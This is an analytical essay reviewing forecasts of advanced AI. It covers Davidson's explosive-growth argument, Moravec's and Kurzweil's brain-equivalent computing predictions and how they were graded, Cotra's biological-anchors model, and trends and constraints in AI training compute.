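Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), sets out the opposing argument from growth theory. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth gradually accelerated. That feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children. Investment can add machines to an economy but cannot add workers in the same way. Doubling capital alone raises output by only about 23 percent when capital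 earns 30 percent of income, while doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

Machines that could do everything workers do would restore the feedback. Investment would increase labour as well as capital, and the extra output would pay for more of both. Some of the new labour could do research. Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Such an increase is hard to repeat with people but might be easy with copies of a program. Better technology would shorten each doubling of output. Davidson calls growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30 percent a year. Output would then double every 2.6 years, compared with about every 23 years at the recent growth rate of about 3 percent. On this view, two centuries of slow, steady growth are poor evidence against an acceleration, because no machine in that time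 could replace workers in general.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that machines could do everything. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and nothing could replace that tenth, they could produce at most ten times as much, however fast machines did the rest. The same limit applies to a program when a tenth of it has to run in sequence. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), reviews objections of this kind, including physical bottlenecks and regulation. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence in it is not justified.

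Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising AI and adapting it to each workplace, so output would grow only as fast as people can do that work. Davidson's argument depends on AI taking over that work too. To decide between them, researchers would need to see whether firms can increase their output by adding AI systems without adding hours of human work, including the hours spent installing, checking and correcting those systems. If firms did this across the economy, labour's share of income would fall quickly and growth would speed up. Surveys of chatbot users cannot settle the question, because every use they count involves a person.

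## Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts of brain-equivalent computers

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used the price of computing to predict when machines would be able to do everything people do. Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and Kurzweil is an inventor whose products include a reading machine for the blind. Both men estimated how much computing a human brain does, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to find when that amount would cost about $1,000. They expected machines with human abilities at about that time or a few years later, in the 2020s.

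### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so it would match the retina at

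1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, by Moravec's estimate, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec could have scaled by the number of neurons instead. By his own figures, the brain has 100 billion neurons, only 1,000 times as many as the retina's 100 million, so this would have given a hundredth of his estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate that used neuron counts and came to 10^13 operations per second.

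Moravec used chess to check his estimate for the brain. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. Better programs have also weakened the check, since a modern one could reportedly have beaten Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer, with a tiny fraction of 3 million MIPS.

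Moravec's history of AI is better evidence that capability depends on computing. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had to use cheaper and cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read print, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country.

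The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of Moravec's figure for the brain, 100 million MIPS. He thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what a person could do, so he expected human-like machines only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Going from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings, which would end in about 2016 if each doubling takes a year, 2024 at eighteen months and 2033 at two years. Moravec expected home computers to reach that level before 2030.

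### Five kinds of hardware and a steepening curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that people misjudge the future because they expect change to continue at its present pace. He thought progress speeds up because each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next. His main evidence was a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, based on 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. This number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years from then until 1966, and it was doubling every year by the time he wrote.

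The machines used five kinds of hardware: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepted that progress with each kind follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but he argued that overall growth continues because engineers then switch to another kind. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

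G. Harry Stine's speed curve followed the same logic, and it failed when nothing replaced rockets. Four changes of hardware show that computing can keep improving after a technology is replaced, but they don't show that a sixth technology will be ready when the fifth slows down, and so far none has been. Manufacturers stack memory chips, but most processors are still flat silicon, and the large gains of recent years came from using that silicon differently.

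Kurzweil also gave a mathematical model. Let V be computing speed per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers use computers to design computers. These assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. He then added that spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, so that W grows in proportion to N × V. The growth rate then rises exponentially too, which he called double exponential growth. (The formula he printed at the end of the derivation grows more slowly than that, but the equations themselves do lead to a double exponential.)

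The assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same percentage to knowledge is questionable. The growing research effort behind Moore's law suggests that each further percentage point takes more effort.

The curve that Kurzweil fitted to his data was

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^x − 11),

where x is the number of centuries since 1900. It implies a growth factor of 1.18 a year in 1900, 1.78 in 2000 and 2.18 in 2025. For the brain, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection. The result is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach this speed by 2010. For a $1,000 computer he gave 2023 in one part of the essay and "around 2020" in another. By about 2050, $1,000 would buy as much computing as all human brains together.

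Kurzweil did not think hardware alone would be enough. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he called the software the more controversial part of his forecast. He expected researchers to get much of it by scanning brains in detail and copying how they work. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045, when people would have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

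### What a thousand dollars bought in 2025

The supercomputer forecast came close. Tianhe-2 became the first machine to pass 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s on Linpack in 2013, three years later than predicted, using FP64, the most demanding of the usual number formats.

Forecasts about cheap computers are harder to judge. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, concluded that Kurzweil was wrong by a factor of about 1,000, based on an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and ran at 11 teraFLOP/s. But a graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2019 was already slightly faster. Nvidia's RTX 5080, which went on sale in January 2025 for $999, is a fairer test. The table compares its peak speeds with Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates for the brain and with a later estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy.

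| RTX 5080, by number format | TeraFLOP/s | Share of Moravec's brain (10^14) | Share of Carlsmith's (10^15) | Share of Kurzweil's (2 × 10^16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.004% |
| FP32 | 56 | 56% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| FP4 | 900 | 900% | 90% | 4.5% |
| FP4 with sparsity | 1,801 | 1,800% | 180% | 9% |

The same card therefore equals anywhere from a tiny fraction of a brain to 18 brains. In FP32, Moravec's forecast looks about right, with a few years left before his deadline of 2030. Kurzweil's is too high by a factor of about 350 in FP32 and 22 in FP4. If FP32 speed per dollar keeps growing by 31 percent a year, as it did for Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, $1,000 will buy the speed Kurzweil forecast in about 2047. If speed per dollar instead starts at the FP4 level and grows by 49 percent a year, that will happen in about 2033.

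FP4 is probably closer to what Kurzweil had in mind. He said that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed a simple type of calculation suited to neural networks, which specialised hardware could do at least 100 times more cheaply than a Pentium did ordinary calculations. Chip designers did move in that direction, but FP4 is only 16 times as fast as FP32 on this card. His curve also failed to steepen. From its own value for 2000, about 2.5 billion calculations per second, to the card's FP32 speed is growth by a factor of 1.49 a year. Even with the FP4 speed the factor is 1.67, which is below the 1.78 that Kurzweil took as his starting rate. (Correcting for inflation would raise the final speeds by a factor of less than two.)

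Moravec's forecast looks worse when memory is included. He estimated that the brain's connections store about 100 million megabytes, and he expected computers to continue to have roughly one megabyte of memory per MIPS. The RTX 5080 has 16,000 megabytes, less than a six-thousandth of his estimate for the brain.

#### How much computing a brain does

Neuroscientists cannot yet say which column of the table to use. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and examined four ways of estimating the figure. One method multiplies the number of electrical pulses that pass through the brain's connections each second (10^13 to 10^15) by the number of operations needed to reproduce each pulse's effect (perhaps 1 to 100), which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough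 to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Ajeya Cotra later used his work in the biological-anchors model.

Other estimates of the brain's computing power are far higher. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* discusses an estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s by the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, who thought even that was too low and concluded that brain-like computing was out of reach this century. The comments leave the question open, since present-day programs that imitate the brain may be slow only because nobody has yet made them efficient.

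Kurzweil argued that such disagreements hardly matter, because an error of several orders of magnitude moves the date by only a few years. That is true if computing power doubles every year, because it then grows tenfold in 3.3 years. Tenfold growth takes 5.8 years at 49 percent a year and 8.5 years at 31 percent. At 31 percent, crossing the range from 10^13 to 10^17 takes 34 years, compared with 13 years if computing power doubles annually.

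### From a building to a phone to a blood cell

Kurzweil often illustrated his law with the computer he had used as a student at MIT. In a Computer History Museum (2013) transcript, he describes an IBM 7094 that took up half a building, and says a phone is a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful. Multiplying the two gives a billionfold gain in computing power per dollar. In WBUR's *Ray Kurzweil* (2011), he predicted that in 25 years computers would be another billion times more powerful and 100,000 times smaller, making them the size of a blood cell, and that they would enter the brain through its capillaries.

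The first billionfold gain had taken over 40 years, with a doubling about every year and a half, while the second would need a doubling every ten months.

Making a smartphone 100,000 times smaller would not shrink it to the size of a blood cell either. In his 2001 essay Kurzweil said that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in length every decade, which is a factor of about 400,000 in volume over 25 years, so "100,000 times smaller" must refer to volume. A smartphone of 2011 had a volume of about 60 cubic centimetres. One 100,000 times smaller would take up 0.6 cubic millimetres, the size of a coarse grain of sand and nearly seven million times the volume of a red blood cell. Even the phone's main chip alone, shrunk by the same factor, would be several hundred times too large. At 5.6-fold per decade the chip would reach the size of a blood cell around 2045, but chips no longer shrink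 at that rate. The transistor densities of TSMC's recent processes imply a factor of about 1.5 in length per decade.

Heat is a harder limit than size. A brain gives off about 20 watts. Suppose a billion tiny computers in its capillaries could safely double that heat output, so that each could use 20 billionths of a watt. The RTX 5080 draws up to 360 watts, which works out to about 6 trillionths of a joule per FP32 operation. At that efficiency, each tiny computer could do about 3,000 operations per second, roughly 1/500,000 of an iPad 2's speed. If efficiency kept improving at the recent rate, matching the iPad 2 on that much power would take over 40 generations of chips.

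MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* quotes Kurzweil's description of blood-cell-sized robots that scan the brain from inside and pool their computing over a wireless network, so he could answer that no single device has to match a tablet. But the robots would share the same 20 watts, which at present efficiency would support about 3 trillion operations per second, a fraction of what one graphics card does.

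Known physics allows computers to be much more energy-efficient. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so an operation that erased a thousand bits could in principle use one two-millionth of the energy of an operation on the RTX 5080. A computer the size of a blood cell may therefore be possible, but past improvements in ordinary chips can't be used to predict when one might be built.

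### Brains, milestones and iPods

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near", a reply to Kurzweil. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because human-level software required a scientific understanding of how people think, and that understanding does not grow exponentially. The more researchers learn about the brain, the more special cases and new mechanisms they find, so each further step becomes harder. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake.

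Kurzweil answered that the brain cannot be as complicated as it looks, because the genome that directs its growth contains so little information. In 2001 he had estimated the brain's design at about 100 million bytes, leaving out repetitions in the genome, and compared it to the size of Microsoft Word. The brain repeats the same patterns of connections many times, so researchers would not have to understand each copy separately. This is a good argument that the brain has a compact description, but a short description can take a very long time to work out. The genome also contains instructions for growing a brain, and understanding them requires knowing how cells and chemistry carry them out.

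Fifteen years later, Allen and Greaves look right about neuroscience but largely wrong about software. Nobody has reverse engineered a human brain, and Kurzweil's scanning robots do not exist. But developers have built programs that converse, translate and write code by training large neural networks on text, without first working out how people do these things.

The physicist Theodore Modis objected to Kurzweil's plot of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gaps between milestones kept shrinking. Modis, whose own list of milestones Kurzweil had used, argued that growth in nature follows S-curves and that the choice of milestones was subjective. People know more about recent events and rate them as more important. A scholar in 1500 would have listed printing and gunpowder but few inventions of the ninth century, and so would have found progress speeding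 up towards 1500. Kurzweil pointed out that lists from 15 sources gave much the same line. That shows he did not pick the events to suit himself, but all 15 lists could be biased towards recent history.

The objection weakens the chart of calculating machines less, because speed and price are measurements, but the chart has a smaller weakness of its own. In *Futurist predictions*, a long review from 2022, Luu argues that much of the upward bend in Kurzweil's fitted curve came from data that predate silicon chips, and that chip makers were briefly ahead of their own roadmap when Kurzweil wrote. Luu says it was common knowledge in undergraduate classes by then that Dennard scaling was coming to an end.

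In 2017 the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the example of the iPod, whose storage had doubled almost every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Had this continued, a $400 device would have held 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone held 256. Growth slowed because customers already had room for all their music and no reason to pay for more, not because of a physical limit. A defender of Kurzweil can reply that total demand for storage kept growing but moved to data centres. That defends the general trend, but it doesn't help anyone predict the storage of portable devices.

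### Kurzweil's predictions, graded

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for others to check. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that Kurzweil himself graded his 108 predictions for 2009, rating 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to do the same. For Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine people rated 172 statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, and a second group from a volunteering website did so separately. In 2020, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019. The results for 2019 are from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

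| Graded by | Predictions for | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Website volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Various years | 7% | Not given |

Luu checked a Wikipedia list of predictions that a magazine article had cited as proof of 86 percent accuracy. His result is much lower, partly because he did not accept predictions that were only roughly right. The volunteers judged only 12 percent of the statements about 2019 fully true, which is not far from his figure.

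Much of the disagreement is about what the predictions' wording means. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and later claimed that "many if not most" new chips were three-dimensional. IEEE Spectrum cites a market survey that projected their share at about 25 percent of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest by 2015. Kurzweil also defended his prediction of displays built into glasses by arguing that some existed and that he had not said they would be common. Scores also depend on how graders divide the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, so the failed prediction about intelligent roads scored one out of two.

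These percentages don't show whether Kurzweil is better than other forecasters, since some predictions are much easier than others. The prediction for 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate was that an underclass would still exist. Luu gives the popular physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent, and Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine predictions about his own industry, about 50 percent. Luu admits that he chose Yegge because he remembered him as having a good record, and most of Yegge's predictions looked only five to ten years ahead.

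Kurzweil did better on the price of computing than on how people would use it. A forecast that overstates computing power per dollar by a factor of 22 is about eight years early if that power grows by 49 percent a year. Prices can also fall in many ways, so the failure of nanotube chips to arrive did little harm to the forecast. A prediction about use comes true only if a particular device works, becomes affordable and appeals to people. All the volunteers agreed that five predictions for 2019 were false, and these were mostly about lifelike virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye. Two predictions came true in 2020 because the pandemic moved most meetings and lessons online.

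The distinction between hardware and its use is only part of the explanation. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil had exaggerated changes in hardware and biology and had done much better on software. Speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks all arrived roughly as he described, though some came late. His failed hardware forecasts were mostly about particular devices and materials, which are as hard to predict as fashions. In biology, he wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu puts the actual annual rise at the time at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

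### The right decade

Kurzweil and Moravec still foresaw that intelligent machines could arrive much sooner than most experts expected. Moravec wrote in 1998 that many long-time AI researchers expected them to take a few centuries. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In their 2023 survey, the date was 2047. Kurzweil kept to 2029 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and AI has improved so much since then that the date no longer seems eccentric.

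He also has a $20,000 bet with software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass for human in conversation by 2029. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 judged the program to be the person 73 percent of the time. The bet's test is much harder, since each judge must interview each candidate for two hours.

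Moravec deserves the most credit for claiming that AI had stagnated because its programs ran on weak computers. Neural networks were decades old when researchers began to train them on powerful GPUs, and the networks' abilities then grew quickly. He also expected large computers to do the training and much smaller machines to run copies of the result, which is how people now use open AI models at home. He compared rising computer power to a flood that would cover arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and only much later physical movement and hand-eye coordination. That order has been largely right, as robots are still far behind chatbots.

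In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that computers would learn to read in the 2010s and that people would then have them read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. This route to AI came close to what happened. But he considered copying the brain the most compelling route, and that has contributed little.

There is less support for treating a brain's worth of computing as a threshold. Depending on the number format and the brain estimate, a $1,000 machine passed that threshold years ago or will pass it decades from now, and nothing special happened at any of the possible dates that have passed. Kurzweil's forecast may also have benefited from two errors that nearly cancel out. In FP4, $1,000 buys only 1/22 of the computing he estimated was needed to match the brain, but if Carlsmith's central figure is right, matching the brain takes only 1/20 of Kurzweil's estimate.

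Both men also misjudged who would pay. Moravec thought human-like machines would have to wait for $1,000 brains because nobody would spend $20 million on a substitute for one person. But as his own remarks about copying imply, one trained model can do the work of many people. Companies now spend far more than $20 million to train a model, and larger budgets have driven most of the recent growth in the speed of the leading AI machines. Even a forecaster who knew in 1998 exactly what computing would cost would have had to guess how much of it companies would buy.

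## The biological-anchors forecast and the growth of AI training compute

Kurzweil and Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. Training one takes a separate and much larger amount of computing, and in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around that amount. Her "biological anchors" model estimates the number of operations (FLOP) needed to train a transformative AI model and the number a developer could afford in each future year. The forecast date is the year when the affordable number reaches the number needed. Cotra called her estimates "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released the model, but they became a standard reference. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes the model as the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats.

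### How much computing made a human brain

Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computing had gone into "training" it. The answer depends on what counts as training, so she used six estimates and gave each a weight. The table is based on the summary in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
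| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
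| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from the number of operations a human brain performs by age 32, which is about a billion seconds. At 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate, the total is 10^24. Cotra raised this figure a great deal, partly because engineered products are often much less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low requirement would also have implied that AI systems already trained by 2020 had a good chance of being transformative, which they plainly were not.

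For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. At a few thousand operations a second each, they would perform about 10^41 operations in a billion years.

The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. They use a different calculation:

training compute = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points.

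A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. The middle term, the effective horizon length, is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Very little is needed for a program that predicts the next word, but a program that learns to run research projects might have to finish one before the change could be judged. Cotra considered horizons from one to a billion subjective seconds and named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

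The three lowest anchors together have 30 percent of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 60 percent. The overall median therefore falls within that anchor's range, at around 10^34 FLOP.

### From a requirement to a date

The other half of the model multiplies three quantities:

affordable compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and that this amount would double about every 2.5 years until it had grown a millionfold. She expected better algorithms to halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the output of the world's largest economy. She based that limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

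Combining the two halves gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

A version with a single requirement shows how the inputs produce a date. Suppose transformative AI needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. In 2025 a developer spends $1 billion, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP, and algorithms are four times as efficient as in 2020. The developer can then afford the equivalent of

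10^9 × 4 × 10^17 × 4 = 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

The requirement is about 19 million times as large, which is 24.2 doublings. Spending doubles every 2 years and the other two quantities every 2.5 years, so affordable compute doubles 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 times a year. In 2041 spending reaches a limit of $300 billion, and affordable compute then doubles 0.8 times a year. The developer can afford the training run in 2045.

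| Change to the example | Year reached |
|---|---|
| None | 2045 |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every 4 years instead of every 2.5 | 2050 |
| Requirement ten times as high | 2049 |
| Requirement of 10^32 FLOP (short horizon) | 2037 |
| Requirement of 10^37 FLOP (long horizon) | 2055 |
| A dollar buys ten times as much in 2025 | 2041 |
| Algorithmic efficiency triples every year from 2025 | 2035 |

A tenfold higher requirement delays the forecast date by four years here because spending has already stopped growing. If all three quantities were still growing, the delay would be two and a half years.

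The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model relied mostly on the assumption that Moore's law continues. If computing keeps getting cheaper, any requirement, however absurd, eventually becomes affordable. In the example, though, spending, hardware and algorithms each supply about a third of the doublings. With no hardware progress after 2025, the date is delayed to 2065.

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. She had earlier pictured a model that could do nearly everything remote workers do. The most important reason for the change, which had little to do with the price of computing, was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because such systems could then develop the rest. Automating one field takes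 a smaller model, and AI researchers get quick feedback on their work, so she lowered her estimates of both the model size and the training horizon needed.

She also found that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. Three corrections, by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, raised her figure nearly tenfold. She acknowledged that she had an incentive to change her mind too slowly, since a large revision would make her first estimate look less reasonable.

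### Scaling laws and what they leave out

Cotra had a good reason to treat computing as the scarce input. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Over many powers of ten, they found that

loss = constant × compute^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computing lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. As in weather forecasting and chess, steady gains need exponentially more computing. This regularity lets developers predict a large model's loss from small ones before they pay to train it. But nobody has a formula that turns loss into a list of the tasks a model can do, so the third link of the argument still depends on judgment.

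The formula also assumes that developers divide the computing sensibly between a larger model and more data. For ordinary language models,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

In 2022 DeepMind compared two of its models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times the data, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and it outperformed Gopher. DeepMind concluded that training data should grow in proportion to model size.

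Cotra had assumed that the data needed grows more slowly, in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. Under her rule, a model ten times as large needs 6.3 times as much data and 63 times as much computing, compared with 100 times as much computing under DeepMind's rule. Switching to DeepMind's rule therefore pushes her forecast later. Some readers of her update were puzzled that a way to train good models with less computing could delay transformative AI. It does so only if the model has to be as large as a brain. If the model instead has to reach a certain level of performance, the discovery brings the date forward.

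Since 2024, developers have also relied heavily on two methods that the old scaling laws did not cover. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The second is letting models reason at length before answering. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10^13 FLOP for an answer of 200 tokens and about 4 × 10^15 if it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Five billion of the longer answers take about as much computing as training GPT-4 did, but this computing is not counted as training compute.

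*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that this change explains much of the recent acceleration, and that it altered the relationship Cotra relied on. One commenter replies that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so it cannot replace many further tenfold increases in training compute. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) notes that GPT-5 probably was not built on a much better pretrained model, and takes this as some evidence that OpenAI expected less from further pretraining than from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who counts only pretraining would now miss much of the computing that developers use.

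### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The total for one run is

number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × training time.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers the first two factors. The speed of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year because the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew about 1.6-fold. Total cost rose faster than the number of chips, so the cost per chip grew nearly 1.2-fold a year.

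Training compute grew by twice this factor each year. Developers trained for longer, gave single models a larger share of their machines and kept the chips busier, though part of the difference may come from comparing two datasets. Such gains soon reach a limit. If a one-month training run doubled in length every year, it would take 32 months after five years, and its chips and methods would be obsolete before it finished.

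Once they run out, money has to make up the difference. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, spending must grow by

5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6-fold a year.

Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2026 and the cost grows 3.6-fold a year. It would reach $13 billion in 2028 and $168 billion in 2030, and after four and a half years it would pass $300 billion, about 1 percent of American output. Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, it would take six and a half years to reach $300 billion.

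Companies could spend more than 1 percent, which is only Cotra's guess at what a society would tolerate. But once spending stops growing, training compute can grow only through better price-performance, and it would double about every two years instead of every five months. Cotra made a similar point in a comment on her update, where she said that the spending boom raises the yearly chance of transformative AI while it lasts, and that this chance falls once spending levels off.

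### Four limits before 2030

Electricity or chips may run short before money does. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity, for a network of American data centres | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
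| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Latency is the delay as data pass through the layers of a network and between chips. Training steps have to run one after another, so beyond some size a run cannot finish in a reasonable time, however many chips the developer adds. The data range includes images and video as well as text.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Under DeepMind's rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would use about 800 trillion tokens, near the low end of the supply Epoch AI expected.

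Epoch AI put the training of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimated limit is 400 times as large, so training runs growing fivefold a year would reach it in less than four years, in 2029. Redwood Research's post also forecast that growth in computing would begin to slow at about that time.

In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute of the American power industry, projected that the largest training runs would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts of electricity by 2030. Pilz and colleagues extended their own trends and projected a machine with two million chips that would cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. These are estimates of what is feasible, and a developer would also have to believe that the result was worth the price.

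Most of Cotra's anchors are far higher than even 2 × 10^29 FLOP, but they assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2030, a 2030 training run of that size would be equivalent to about 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, close to her overall median.

### The input that was furthest off

One recent comparison does use a threefold rate. In 2025, John Crox checked a later version of Cotra's model against data and projections from Epoch AI. Tom Davidson had built that version in 2023, adding the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) applies Crox's results to Cotra's original model.

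| Growth factor per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in the largest run | About 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Both together | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.8 follows from the other two figures in its column. Crox's 3.6 is lower than the fivefold growth of recent years partly because it includes projections. Cotra and Davidson's estimates for spending and the price of computing were close, but they left out the growing length of training runs. About three quarters of the total error, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms. After five years, the two combined growth rates give results that differ by a factor of about 230.

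Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They retrained image-recognition programs published between 2012 and 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The most efficient one needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, so the computing required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly towards a narrow benchmark but not towards a model nobody has built.

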